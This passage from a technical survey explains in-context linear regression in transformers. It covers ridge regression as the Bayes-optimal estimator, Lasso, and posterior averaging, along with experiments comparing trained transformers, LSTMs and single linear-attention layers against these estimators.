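Without noise there is no peak, because the remainder is exact and dividing it by a small g adds no error. But a method that only approximates least squares makes small numerical errors, and dividing by a small g can amplify them just as it amplifies noise. So prompts with k close to d are a hard test of accuracy even when the labels are exact.

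### Ridge regression as the Bayes-optimal predictor

Least squares has this problem because it fits the labels as closely as it can, even where a small error in a label would completely change the estimate. Ridge regression avoids it by adding a penalty on the size of the weights. It minimizes

‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²,

and its solution is

ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The matrix in this formula has an inverse for any λ > 0, even when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

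For Gaussian weights and noise, one value of λ makes ridge regression the best possible predictor. Suppose each coordinate of w has mean 0 and variance τ², and each label error has variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of w given the prompt is proportional to the density of the labels given w, times the density of w before any examples:

exp(−‖y − Xw‖²/2σ²) · exp(−‖w‖²/2τ²).

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2σ² gives

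‖y − Xw‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖²,

apart from a constant. This is the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ², the noise variance divided by the prior variance of the weights. Because the expression is quadratic in w, the density is Gaussian, and the mean of a Gaussian is also its highest point. The ridge solution is therefore the average of w given the prompt, which makes its predictions Bayes-optimal. In the standard setup τ² = 1, so the best penalty is simply σ².

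This derivation takes the inputs as given and assumes nothing about their distribution. The same ridge formula is therefore still optimal when the inputs are correlated or stretched, provided the distributions of the weights and the noise don't change.

As σ² tends to zero, the ridge penalty does too, and the ridge solution tends to the minimum-norm least-squares solution. So least squares is the best predictor on the noiseless task.

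Ridge shrinks the least-squares estimate separately along perpendicular directions in which the prompt's inputs are uncorrelated. If γ² is the sum of the inputs' squared components along one of these directions, ridge multiplies the estimate in that direction by γ²/(γ² + λ). With λ = 1, a direction with γ² = 20 keeps 95% of its estimate, while one with γ² = 0.015 keeps only 1.5%. The penalty therefore has little effect where the data are informative and nearly removes the estimates that cause the peak.

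Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove that with standard Gaussian inputs and the best penalty, the expected error of ridge never increases when examples are added. The best penalty is dσ²/‖w‖², which is the same for every k. For weights with squared length d, the normalized error is the expected value of

(1/d) Σ_i σ²/(γ_i² + σ²).

No term exceeds 1, so ridge is never worse on average than predicting zero. When the γ_i² are listed in order of size, adding an example cannot lower any of them, so no term can grow. The theorem holds for each fixed w, which is stronger than a result averaged over random weights. But it needs assumptions about the data, and Nakkiran and colleagues construct a counterexample with non-Gaussian inputs and noise that varies with the input.

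At k = 20, d = 20 and σ² = 1, the expected error of least squares is infinite. The high-dimensional formula of Lu and colleagues gives an error of about 0.2 for ridge, less than half that of rescaled averaging. With k = 40 examples, ridge and least squares both have an error of about 0.05. Noise therefore matters most for choosing between ridge and least squares when k is near d.

Ridge gets closer to rescaled averaging when the labels are very noisy. When σ² is much larger than every γ², the term σ²I dominates the matrix that ridge inverts, so the estimate is nearly a multiple of Xᵀy. At σ² = 20 and k = 40, least squares and plain averaging both have errors slightly above 1, while rescaled averaging has an error of 0.51 and ridge about 0.4.

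Choosing the best penalty requires knowing how noisy the labels are. In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) consider a mixture of tasks in which the noise has a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.5. The best penalties for the two noise levels differ by a factor of 25. The Bayes-optimal predictor averages the ridge predictions from the two penalties, weighting each by the probability of its noise level given the prompt.

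### When other estimators are better

Ridge regression is optimal when the weights are Gaussian with equal variance. If we know something more specific about them, another estimator can do better with the same examples.

**Sparse weights.** Suppose we know that most of the weights are zero. Lasso uses this by penalizing the sum of the absolute weights instead of the sum of their squares:

‖Xw − y‖² + λ Σ_j |w_j|.

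Ridge leaves many small weights because shrinking them further barely lowers its squared penalty. Halving a weight of 0.01, for example, lowers its square by less than 0.0001. Lasso's absolute-value penalty has the same slope however small the weight is, so Lasso sets many weights to exactly zero. Lasso has no closed-form solution in general, so programs compute it by iteration.

Garg and colleagues tested Lasso on tasks where only 3 of the 20 weights are nonzero. Its error was 0.62 with 5 examples and 0.08 with 10, on a scale where predicting zero scores 1. Minimum-norm least squares has expected errors of 0.75 and 0.5 on the same tasks, because the examples span a random subspace, which on average captures the same share of a sparse weight vector as of any other. For noisy labels, Bai and colleagues give Lasso's error with k examples as proportional to r·log(d)/k when r of the d weights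 are nonzero, compared with d/k for least squares. Lasso's advantage is therefore greatest when d is large and r is small.

Lasso makes good use of sparsity, but it is not the best possible predictor for these tasks. There are 1,140 ways to choose 3 coordinates out of 20, and with probability 1, only the correct choice can fit four noiseless examples. A program that tried every choice would therefore find w exactly from those four, while Lasso still has an error of 0.62 with five. Lasso avoids this search, which quickly becomes impractical as d and r grow.

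**A finite list of possible weights.** Suppose instead that w is always one of M known vectors w_1, ..., w_M, each equally likely. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, give the Bayes-optimal estimate for this case:

ŵ = Σ_i p_i w_i, where p_i is proportional to exp(−Σ_j (y_j − w_i·x_j)²/2σ²).

This is the posterior average over the list, which gives more weight to vectors that fit the examples well. If the list contains (1, 2) and (2, 1) and the only example is the input (1, 0) with label 1.2, the two vectors miss the label by 0.2 and 0.8. With a noise variance of 0.25, their weights are 0.77 and 0.23, so the estimate is (1.23, 1.77).

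When w is on the list, this estimator can be far more accurate than ridge. Without noise, one example is enough to identify the right vector from a list of random ones, even in 20 dimensions, where least squares would still have an error of 0.95.

But the estimate is always an average of listed vectors, so it can be poor when w is not on the list. With a long prompt, nearly all the weight goes to the listed vector closest to w, and further examples cannot reduce the remaining distance. Garg and colleagues found that the closest of 10,000 random vectors in 20 dimensions still has an error of about 0.5. Lu and colleagues point out that the posterior average is a kernel smoother, with the listed weight vectors in place of example inputs. Like the smoothers described earlier, it therefore does poorly in high dimensions, and the list must grow exponentially with d to keep the error on new tasks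 below a fixed level.

Raventós and colleagues note that a transformer trained on a finite list of weights would have to compute this posterior average to reach the lowest possible training loss. Ridge regression would give a higher training loss but predict better on weights outside the list. The two estimators make clearly different predictions when the list is short, so researchers can test which one a trained model follows.

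## Which estimators do trained transformers match?

On the standard noiseless task in 20 dimensions, a trained transformer is nearly as accurate as least squares and far more accurate than averaging. With 20 examples, Garg and colleagues measured a normalized error of 0.02 for their model, against 0 for least squares and about 1 for averaging. With 40 examples, the model's error was 0.0006, while averaging's was still about 0.5. Averaging would need 35,000 examples to reach 0.0006.

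The transformer matches least squares only approximately. The error of least squares is 0.05 with 19 examples and 0 with 20, and the transformer's error with 20 examples is between these values. Its typical miss is then about 0.6, on outputs of typical size 4.5. Small numerical errors also do the most harm at this prompt length. By 40 examples, the typical miss falls to 0.1.

### Could the network have memorized its training tasks?

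Garg and colleagues considered whether the network had memorized whole prompts or weight vectors. It was almost certainly never trained on a prompt close to a test prompt, because the inputs of a 40-example prompt alone consist of 800 random numbers. Stored weight vectors would not explain its accuracy either, because even the best one would give an error of about 0.2, more than 300 times the network's error at 40 examples.

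A second experiment supported the same conclusion with a much shorter list. The researchers trained a model on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors, with fresh inputs for every prompt. On new tasks, the best vector on that list gives an error of about 0.5, yet the model was almost as accurate as the original one. Even a model trained on 1,000 vectors made clearly better predictions than always predicting zero.

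This argument rules out a network that looks up a single stored vector, but not one that combines several, since any 20 linearly independent vectors can be combined to give w exactly. Finding the right combination from the examples is itself a regression problem, however, so such a network would still be doing regression.

### Queries that separate the estimators

Garg and colleagues tested how the model's prediction depends on the query, which a low average error doesn't show. They fixed the examples in a prompt and computed the gradient of the prediction with respect to the query. For a method that predicts ŵ·x_query, this gradient is ŵ itself. Over 1,280 prompts, and for every number of examples, the gradient pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the projection of w onto the span of the example inputs, which is the minimum-norm least-squares solution. The averaging estimate is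 much less well aligned. With 40 examples, the cosine of the angle between it and w is about 0.8, and rescaling the estimate cannot change that angle.

Other tests used examples and queries on which the baselines behave differently. In one, all example inputs in a prompt share a randomly chosen pattern of signs, so they lie in the same orthant, the 20-dimensional version of a quadrant. The query is unrestricted and almost always lies in a different orthant, since there are about a million. The model's error was 0.062 with 20 examples and 0.004 with 40. These errors are three and seven times those on ordinary prompts, but still small. Nearest neighbors does far worse here because every neighbor differs in sign from the query in about half of the coordinates, and averaging neighbors that share the same signs cannot correct this.

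The orthant test is even stronger evidence against averaging. Within one orthant, the product of two different coordinates always has the same sign, and its mean is ±2/π (about ±0.64) instead of 0. The matrix S from the earlier sections therefore doesn't tend to the identity, and averaging is no longer consistent. By the same calculation as before, the error of averaging tends to 7.7 as the number of examples grows, and no rescaling brings it below about 0.9. Least squares corrects for these correlations. The sign pattern changes with every prompt, so the transformer has to work out the correction from the examples in the prompt.

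In another test, the query is at right angles to all the example inputs, which is possible only when k < d. The examples contain no information about the right answer, so the best prediction is 0, with an error of 1. Any other prediction adds its average square, divided by d, to that error. The model's error was close to 1, so its predictions were close to 0. Averaging would also predict 0, because every dot product x_i·x_query is zero, but nearest neighbors would predict the mean of three unrelated labels and have a larger error.

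When the query is a copy of one of the examples, the results reverse. Copying the nearest neighbor's label gives the right answer, while averaging with 20 examples predicts roughly twice the right label, because the matching example contributes about the full label and the other 19 together contribute nearly as much again. The transformer's error was 0.001 with 10 or 20 examples and 0.0005 with 40. Of the baselines compared, only least squares does well on all of these tests.

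### Measuring agreement between predictions

Akyürek and colleagues measured the squared difference between two sets of predictions, and they also compared weights. To find the transformer's implied weights, they kept the examples fixed, collected its predictions for many new queries, and fitted a linear function to them. They then compared the fitted weights with the reference method's ŵ.

Their main model had 16 layers and worked on problems in d = 8 dimensions. By both measures, its squared difference from least squares, divided by d, was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. The other reference methods matched the model less closely. They included ridge regression with fixed penalties, one gradient step on all the examples at once, one pass of gradient descent using one example at a time, and two versions of nearest neighbors, which matched worst.

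The agreement is most informative for prompts with fewer than 8 examples. With 4 examples, half of w is undetermined on average, and least squares has an error of 0.5. The transformer's predictions differ from those of least squares by less than 0.01, so the two methods make nearly the same mistakes on each prompt.

On this task, however, any sufficiently accurate model must agree with least squares, because least squares is Bayes-optimal here and a model's excess error equals its squared difference from least squares. Comparing predictions directly is more useful when the reference method is not optimal, because two methods can have the same excess error but make different predictions.

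### Does the match follow the training distribution?

Akyürek and colleagues tested whether transformers have a built-in tendency toward least squares, even when another estimator is better. They added noise to the labels and varied both the noise variance σ² and the variance τ² of the task's weights. For every combination, the ridge penalty that best fit the transformer's predictions was the Bayes-optimal one, σ²/τ². The transformer was not given either variance, so it had to learn their ratio during training.

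Learning a ridge penalty does not lower a model's training loss when the training data has no noise. Garg and colleagues tested a model trained on such data on prompts with label noise of variance 1. Its error followed that of least squares, including the peak near 20 examples that the right ridge penalty would have prevented.

*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2024) tests a case where the Bayes-optimal predictor is neither least squares nor ridge. In its 10-dimensional task, the first weight is either 3 or −3 with equal probability, and the other nine are standard Gaussian. If the sign were known, the best predictor would subtract the first coordinate's contribution from every label and fit the other nine weights by minimum-norm least squares. Because the sign is unknown, the Bayes-optimal predictor does this for both signs and averages the two predictions,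 weighting each by the probability of its sign given the labels. The transformer's errors and implied weights almost exactly matched those of this predictor at all prompt lengths. Panwar and colleagues argue that the model doesn't need to identify the type of task before solving it, because the weighted average does both at once.

But transformers do not always reach the Bayes-optimal predictor. Garg and colleagues also trained a model on tasks in which only 3 of the 20 weights are nonzero. Its error was 0.58 with 5 examples and 0.09 with 10, close to Lasso's 0.62 and 0.08. An exhaustive search would have no error with 5 examples, so the transformer matches a practical method here but is far from optimal on short prompts. In the ridge and two-sign tasks, where transformers did match the optimal predictor, that predictor takes little computation.

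### How large does the network need to be?

Akyürek and colleagues varied the number of layers on noiseless prompts and looked at which reference method came closest when there were fewer examples than dimensions. They found three ranges:

- With one layer, the closest method was a single gradient step.
- With two to four layers, it was ridge regression.
- With eight or more layers, it was least squares.

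The one-layer result is only weak evidence that small transformers learn to average. A gradient step from zero gives a multiple of the averaging estimate, and it matched the one-layer transformer better than the other estimators compared. However, the fit was still poor in absolute terms.

In the middle range, a ridge-like prediction on noiseless prompts reflects the limits of a shallow network rather than an adjustment for noise, because the best penalty for such prompts is zero. Lowering the ridge penalty moves the estimate from the direction of averaging to least squares. A network that improved smoothly with depth from averaging to least squares could therefore pass close to ridge without switching between three separate algorithms.

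The network's width, the number of values it holds at each position, also matters. Akyürek and colleagues found that ridge-like predictions required a width of at least 16 for 8-dimensional problems and 32 for 16-dimensional ones. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 12-layer models with a single attention head, trained on the 20-dimensional task. Models of width 32 or 64 matched least squares, and narrower ones did not. In both papers the required width is at most about twice the problem's dimension d, far less than the d² values needed to hold a matrix such as XᵀX at one position.

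Garg and colleagues varied both network size and dimension, training on problems of 10 to 50 dimensions and testing with twice as many examples as dimensions. The error rose with dimension and fell with network size. A network's error in 20 dimensions is therefore a poor guide to its error in 50.

### How many training tasks does it take?

In most of these experiments, every training prompt has a new w. Raventós and colleagues instead drew M weight vectors before training and used only those in the training prompts. The posterior average over these M vectors then achieves the lowest training loss, while ridge is the best predictor for new Gaussian weights (see the previous section).

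Their main experiments used 8 dimensions, up to 16 examples per prompt and label noise of variance 0.25. The transformer had 8 layers and trained on 128 million prompts for every value of M. The researchers tested it on new prompts from the listed tasks and on new tasks, and measured the squared difference between its predictions and those of each estimator.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's predictions closely matched the posterior average. They were nearly optimal on the training tasks and poor on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, both the transformer and the posterior average approached ridge, but the transformer did so with far fewer tasks. It was therefore far more accurate on new tasks than the posterior average, which minimizes the expected training loss, but its loss on the training tasks was somewhat higher.

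This change was gradual at a fixed amount of training, but Raventós and colleagues found a threshold when they increased the number of prompts per task, using larger batches or more steps. Below about 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, more training moved the model toward the posterior average and away from ridge. Above 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, more training moved it toward ridge, even though it saw each task thousands of times. The researchers infer that with unlimited training the change would become a sharp transition.

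A model can do well on new tasks after a given amount of training and still be below the threshold. The model that Garg and colleagues trained on 10,000 weight vectors might have become worse on new tasks with much longer training, although its prompts had no noise and the threshold may be different in that setting.

One possible explanation is that the network cannot store thousands of vectors precisely and uses a blurred version of the list. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each vector in the posterior average with a small Gaussian cloud, choosing the width that gave the lowest error on new tasks. The transformer was still more accurate than this smoothed estimator. Widening the network from 128 to 1,024 numbers per position also did not change the threshold, though it might have if storage were the limit. Weight decay, which penalizes large network weights during training,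 lowered the threshold. Raventós and colleagues suggest that some similar pressure toward simpler solutions is present even without explicit weight decay, but their experiments do not identify it.

The threshold grew slowly with dimension, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks in 8 dimensions to 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32. With about a million training tasks, the transformer stayed equally close to ridge in all three cases, while the posterior average got further from ridge as the dimension rose.

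### Theories of task diversity

Lu and colleagues worked out a version of this transition mathematically, for a single layer of linear attention. They measured the difference between a model's error on new tasks and its error on training tasks. In the limit of long prompts and many training prompts, and with noiseless labels, this gap is

1 − M/d when M < d, and 0 when M > d.

This is the average share of a new w's squared length that lies outside the span of M random weight vectors, so the gap is what one would expect if the layer predicted nothing about directions outside that span. The gap disappears once the training tasks span the whole space. With prompts of more realistic length, it never reaches zero, but it shrinks in proportion to d/M, much faster than the gap for the posterior average.

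In 8 dimensions this theory would put the transition at 8 tasks, not at 16,000 or more. The two numbers don't conflict, because the models differ in what they can compute. A single linear layer cannot compute the exponential weights in the posterior average, so it cannot memorize a long list of tasks even if that would lower its training loss. A deep softmax transformer can approximate these weights, so it needs far more tasks before long training produces ridge. Lu and colleagues also observed a transition from memorization to generalization in full transformers, although they did not expect the linear layer's exact algorithm to carry over.

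Generalization depends on which directions the training tasks cover, as well as on the number of tasks. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, June 2026) analyzes a linear-attention layer trained on tasks whose weight vectors w come from several low-dimensional subspaces that share some directions. The layer generalizes to any w in the combined span of these subspaces, including combinations that never occur in training. Outside the span it does not generalize, and its error depends on the angle between the new task's subspace and the training subspaces. This suggests that some apparent successes on unfamiliar tasks are less surprising than they look, since the new tasks may well be combinations of directions seen in training.

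When Garg and colleagues trained without a curriculum, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped sharply. Kwon and colleagues found in their analysis that training on overlapping subspaces shortens this plateau compared with drawing tasks from one Gaussian over the same total span. The network first fits the directions the subspaces share, which takes most of the time, and then quickly fits the others. Kwon and colleagues saw the same speedup in experiments with a GPT-2-style model in 15 dimensions.

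### Do transformers make full use of long prompts?

The transformer of Garg and colleagues needed 40 examples to reach an error of 0.0006, while least squares gets below that error with 20. A transformer's error can therefore be small even when it needs many more examples than least squares to reach the same accuracy.

*Technical Debt in In-Context Learning* (Joo and Klabjan, 2025) measured this systematically on a different regression task. The input is a single number, and the output is a random sum of sines and cosines plus noise. Each prompt uses between 1 and 10 frequencies, and the model isn't told how many. For a given number of frequencies, the function is linear in the sines and cosines, so the Bayes-optimal predictor averages the ridge predictions for each possible number, weighted by that number's probability given the examples.

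For the easier accuracy targets, which took about 19 examples on average, the transformer needed at most 1.1 times as many examples as the Bayes-optimal predictor. For the hardest targets, it needed about 1.45 times as many. Simpler methods that choose one number of frequencies and ignore the others did worse than the transformer on short prompts and better on long ones.

The reason is that the transformer's squared difference from the Bayes-optimal prediction stopped shrinking after a few examples. Suppose the optimal error falls as C/k and the transformer has a constant extra error e. To reach a total error q, the optimal predictor needs C/q examples and the transformer needs C/(q − e), so the ratio is

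q/(q − e).

If the transformer's extra error e is a tenth of the target error, it needs 1.11 times as many examples as the optimal estimator. If e is 31% of the target, it needs 1.45 times as many. It can never reach a target below e. Even if e stays the same, the inefficiency gets worse as the optimal error falls.

The inefficiency was already present within the training range of 50 examples, though part of the loss could come from testing on longer prompts, which had up to 100. Larger models and longer training prompts lowered the extra error without removing it. Joo and Klabjan conclude that the problem is intrinsic to in-context learning and support this with a theorem. But the theorem assumes the main thing it would need to prove, that the extra error stays above some fixed level on long prompts. Their experiments support that assumption for GPT-2-style models on this task, but it may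 not hold for every architecture or training method.

### Are the results specific to transformers?

The LSTM, the standard network for sequences before transformers, is a recurrent network that reads one item at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM on the 20-dimensional task in the same way as their transformers. It learned to use the examples, but its error was much higher than the transformers'. Its error curve over prompt length resembled that of Newton's iteration stopped after 5 steps, well before the iteration reaches least squares.

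The LSTM resembled five steps of Newton's iteration only in average error. In a further test, Fu and colleagues gave it n examples and then repeated one of them as the query. The LSTM was more accurate on recent examples than on early ones, whereas five steps of Newton's iteration have no such bias because they treat all examples alike. The LSTM was more like online gradient descent, which updates its estimate after each example and does not revisit earlier ones. With a suitable step size, each update fits the newest example exactly and can undo part of the fit to older ones.

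Fu and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's limited memory forces it to learn this way, whereas attention can return to any example. Limited memory cannot be the whole explanation, because exact least squares can also process examples one at a time by keeping running totals of XᵀX and Xᵀy. In 20 dimensions these totals contain 230 distinct numbers, which a recurrent network of moderate size could in principle store. Training may fail to find that solution.

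Bhattamishra and colleagues also found that LSTMs did worse than transformers on linear regression, as did DSS, a state-space model that, like an LSTM, carries a fixed-size memory along the sequence. Hyena, which replaces attention with long convolutions, came closest to the transformer. Liu and colleagues compared a Hyena model, the state-space model Mamba and two transformers with the usual baselines, but mostly on nonlinear tasks and with 50,000 training steps instead of 500,000. On one of these tasks their GPT-2-style model sometimes did worse than predicting zero, so its results probably reflect short training as much as architecture.

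The tasks of Bhattamishra and colleagues with bits as inputs give a wider comparison. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the last query of a prompt:

| Task | Averaging | Nearest neighbors | LSTM | DSS | Hyena | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 68.2 | 81.3 | 100 | 97.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Majority | 80.9 | 67.8 | 91.2 | 90.7 | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| Parity of 2 out of 10 bits | 48.5 | 81.7 | 51.1 | 49.7 | 52.0 | 53.7 |
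| Nearest neighbor | 66.6 | 100 | 79.1 | 81.5 | 85.5 | 100 |

On the first two tasks, all the trained networks beat both baselines, and the LSTM does about as well as the transformer. The LSTM's poor performance on linear regression is therefore not due to a general inability to learn in context.

The parity task asks whether exactly one of two relevant bits is 1, without saying which two bits are relevant. All the trained networks were close to guessing, although nearest neighbors was right 81.7% of the time on the same prompts. So a trained transformer can do worse than a simple baseline, even one it is able to compute. The last row shows that it can compute nearest neighbors, because it got every answer right on a task where the correct answers are those of that method. On linear regression, then, the transformer doesn't resemble nearest neighbors because of what it was trained to predict,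 not because of what its architecture can express.

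## What does a single attention layer compute?

A 12-layer transformer's predictions come close to those of least squares, but many different computations could produce them. A single layer of linear attention is simple enough that theorists can work out exactly what it computes after training. On the standard task, it computes the rescaled averaging estimator, which is also the result of one step of gradient descent.

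### One gradient step from zero

Gradient descent starts from a guess v for the weights and moves it in the direction that lowers the squared error fastest. Take the loss

L(v) = (1/2k) Σ_i (v·x_i − y_i)².

Its gradient is

(1/k) Σ_i (v·x_i − y_i) x_i,

so each example contributes its input multiplied by the current error on that example. If v = 0, every prediction is 0 and the error on example i is −y_i. The gradient is then −(1/k) Σ_i y_i x_i, or −w_avg. A step of size η against it gives

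v_1 = η w_avg.

One gradient step from zero therefore gives the averaging estimator multiplied by the step size. In the earlier example with inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) and labels 1 and 3, a step of size 1 gives (2, 1.5). A step of size 0.8 gives (1.6, 1.2), which is the closest that any step size gets to the true weights (1, 2).

A second step would use the errors left by the first, which started from zero and had no earlier prediction to correct. The weights (2, 1.5) predict 2 and 3.5 for the two examples, which is too high by 1 and 0.5, so a second step of size 1 moves the estimate to (1.25, 1.25). More steps of this kind eventually bring the estimate to the least-squares solution.

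### How one attention layer takes the step

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) gave explicit weights with which one linear-attention layer makes this prediction. Each example occupies one position, which holds the vector e_i = (x_i, y_i). The query's position holds (x_query, 0). In block form, with a semicolon between rows, the matrices are

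W_K = W_Q = [I 0; 0 0] and W_V = [0 0; 0 −1],

where I is the d × d identity matrix. The key and query matrices keep the input and erase the label. The value matrix erases the input and keeps the label with its sign reversed. A final matrix multiplies the result by η.

The score between example i and the query is then x_i·x_query, and the value of example i is −y_i in the last slot. The layer averages score times value over the examples and adds the result to what the query's position already holds. The last slot therefore changes from 0 to

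−(η/k) Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_query) = −η w_avg·x_query.

The value in this slot, with its sign reversed, is the prediction after one gradient step. In the example above, the query (1, −1) has scores of 1 and 0 with the two inputs. With η = 1, the prediction is (1·1 + 0·3)/2 = 0.5, the same as before.

The layer performs the same operation at every example's position, changing the label y_j to y_j − η w_avg·x_j. The labels 1 and 3 become −1 and −0.5, which are the residuals after the first step. A second layer of the same kind could use them to take another step.

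This construction needs each input and its label in the same position, but Garg and colleagues put them in separate positions. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer attention model on separate positions and found that its loss matched that of one gradient step, not two. Shortly before the loss dropped to that level, the first layer's output became sensitive to the neighboring position, which suggests that this layer had learned to copy each label into its input's position. They could not train this model with linear attention in the first layer, so they used softmax there.

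### Do trained layers have these weights?

A construction proves only that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear-attention layer on noiseless tasks with 10 dimensions and 10 examples, drawing each input coordinate uniformly between −1 and 1. They compared it with one gradient step, using the step size that worked best over 10,000 tasks. The two methods had the same loss and made almost the same predictions.

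They also compared the trained weights with the constructed ones. Only the products of the matrices affect the output, and doubling one product while halving the other leaves it unchanged. After correcting for this, the two sets of matrices looked the same, and a layer with weights halfway between them had the same loss as either. On inputs from a wider range than in training, the trained layer and the gradient step became inaccurate in the same way.

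This is much stronger evidence than a match in average error. But the method the layer learned is not accurate. By the same calculation as for Gaussian inputs, the best single step on these tasks has about half the error of always predicting zero, while least squares has no error with 10 noiseless examples.

### Why this is the best a linear layer can do

Mahankali and colleagues proved that for standard Gaussian inputs and weights, with Gaussian label noise, any one-layer linear-attention model with the lowest possible expected loss makes the prediction of one gradient step. The reason lies in how little such a layer can learn about a prompt. Its output depends on the examples only through three sums:

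- Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ, which contains no labels
- Σ_i y_i x_i, which is k times the averaging estimate
- Σ_i y_i², the total squared size of the labels

Two symmetries of the task rule out almost everything the layer could do with these sums. First, reversing the sign of every label gives a prompt that is just as likely as the original, and its correct answer also changes sign. The first and third sums don't change when the labels are reversed, so any contribution from them is as likely to move the prediction in the wrong direction as in the right one. Such contributions increase the error on average, so the best layer has none. This leaves a fixed matrix times Σ_i y_i x_i.

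The second symmetry is rotation. The inputs and weights have no preferred direction, so the best matrix must act the same in every direction and is therefore a multiple of the identity. The prediction is then η Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_query), and only η is left to choose.

Since Σ_i y_i x_i = k w_avg, choosing η means choosing a multiple of the averaging estimate. The best choice is η = 1/(k + d + 1 + σ²), which gives the rescaled averaging estimator derived earlier.

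Ridge has a lower error, but the layer cannot compute it, because that would require inverting a matrix that changes from prompt to prompt.

### Inputs with unequal covariance

When the inputs have covariance matrix Λ, the averaging estimator converges to Λw, so the best layer has to correct for Λ. Mahankali and colleagues proved that if the weights w have covariance Λ⁻¹, the best layer multiplies the averaging estimate by a constant times Λ⁻¹. That assumption about w makes the proof short, because a change of coordinates reduces the problem to the standard one.

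Zhang and colleagues kept standard Gaussian weights and proved that training actually reaches the best layer. They studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the expected loss over unlimited noiseless prompts. The loss is not convex in the layer's weights, so training could in principle get stuck. From small starting values of a particular form, however, it converges to a layer that predicts

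ŷ = x_queryᵀ Γ⁻¹ w_avg, where Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr Λ/N) I.

N is the number of examples in each training prompt, and tr Λ is the sum of the input variances. Researchers call this a preconditioned gradient step because the layer multiplies the gradient by the fixed matrix Γ⁻¹.

A short calculation shows where Γ comes from. The best fixed matrix for estimating w from w_avg is

E[w w_avgᵀ] (E[w_avg w_avgᵀ])⁻¹.

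Since w_avg = Sw and w has identity covariance, the first factor is E[S] = Λ. The matrix inside the inverse is E[S²], which for Gaussian inputs equals Λ² + (1/N)(Λ² + (tr Λ)Λ) = ΛΓ. The product is therefore Λ(ΛΓ)⁻¹ = Γ⁻¹.

If Λ = I, then tr Λ = d and Γ = [(N + d + 1)/N] I. Applying Γ⁻¹ scales the averaging estimate by N/(N + d + 1), the multiplier found earlier for the noiseless case.

The layer shrinks some directions more than others when their variances differ. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 4 and 1, and training prompts have 20 examples. The diagonal entries of Γ are then 4.45 and 1.30. For w = (1, 1), the averaging estimate on a very long prompt is (4, 1), and the layer turns it into about (0.90, 0.77). This removes most of the distortion, but the estimate is still too small, especially in the direction with less variance.

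More examples in the test prompt cannot remove this remaining error, because Γ depends on N and stays fixed after training. With Λ = I, d = 20 and N = 40, the estimate converges to 0.66w, which leaves a normalized error of 0.12. Zhang and colleagues show that this remaining error shrinks as 1/N², while the rest of the error is inversely proportional to the length of the test prompt.

### Why a fixed matrix cannot adapt

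The correction also fails if a prompt's inputs have a different covariance matrix, Λ_new, from the one in training. The averaging estimate then converges to Λ_new w, and a layer trained on long prompts multiplies it by roughly Λ⁻¹, which gives roughly Λ⁻¹Λ_new w. If all inputs are three times as large as in training, the estimated weights are about nine times too large. Least squares still finds the right weights because it computes its correction, S⁻¹, from the prompt.

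Training on many different covariance matrices does not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues considered prompts in which each coordinate's variance λ is drawn anew from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The layer can still store only one matrix, and with long prompts the best one is I/3. The layer's estimate of each weight is then λ/3 times the true weight, which is correct only for coordinates with λ = 3.

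The compromise multiplier is 1/3 rather than 1 because coordinates with high variance contribute most of the squared error. If the layer multiplies the averaging estimate by a, the error from a coordinate with variance λ is proportional to λ(aλ − 1)². The average error is lowest at a = E[λ²]/E[λ³] = 2/6. Even with unlimited examples, the layer's error is still a third of the error from always predicting zero. To do better, the model would have to estimate each variance from the prompt and divide by it, which one linear-attention layer cannot do.

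### How many training tasks does the layer need?

These results assume unlimited training prompts. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) studies how well the layer performs after training on T tasks, with one prompt from each. The paper simplifies the layer further by training the d × d preconditioning matrix directly, which makes the loss convex.

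When all inputs have equal variance and T is large, their upper bound on the extra error relative to the best matrix is proportional to d²/T, ignoring logarithms. This is what one might expect for a matrix with d² entries. The bound can be far smaller when a few directions contain most of the variance, because mistakes in the other entries hardly affect predictions. For example, if each coordinate has half the variance of the one before, the bound does not depend on d.

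Wu and colleagues present their bound as theoretical support for Raventós and colleagues' finding that transformers can generalize from a limited number of tasks. The support is indirect because the bound covers a layer that makes a single pass over the tasks and, unlike a deep transformer, cannot memorize a list of them.

### How close does the layer come to ridge?

Wu and colleagues also compared the best layer with optimally tuned ridge regression. For standard Gaussian weights, the two estimates are

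ridge: (S + (σ²/k) I)⁻¹ w_avg

layer: ((1 + 1/N)Λ + ((tr Λ + σ²)/N) I)⁻¹ w_avg.

The layer uses the input distribution's covariance Λ where ridge uses the prompt's own covariance S. Its penalty is also larger because it adds tr Λ to the noise variance. The added term accounts for chance correlations between coordinates, which the layer cannot correct without S. With 20 standard Gaussian coordinates and σ² = 1, the layer's penalty is 21 and the ridge penalty is 1.

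Wu and colleagues prove that the two errors agree up to a constant factor under two conditions. The variance of the noiseless outputs must be at most about as large as the noise variance, and test prompts must be about as long as training prompts. The first condition excludes most of the tasks in the experiments described so far. For d = 20 and prompts of 40 examples, the errors compare as follows:

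| Noise variance σ² | Error of the best layer | Error of ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.35 | about 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.51 | about 0.4 |

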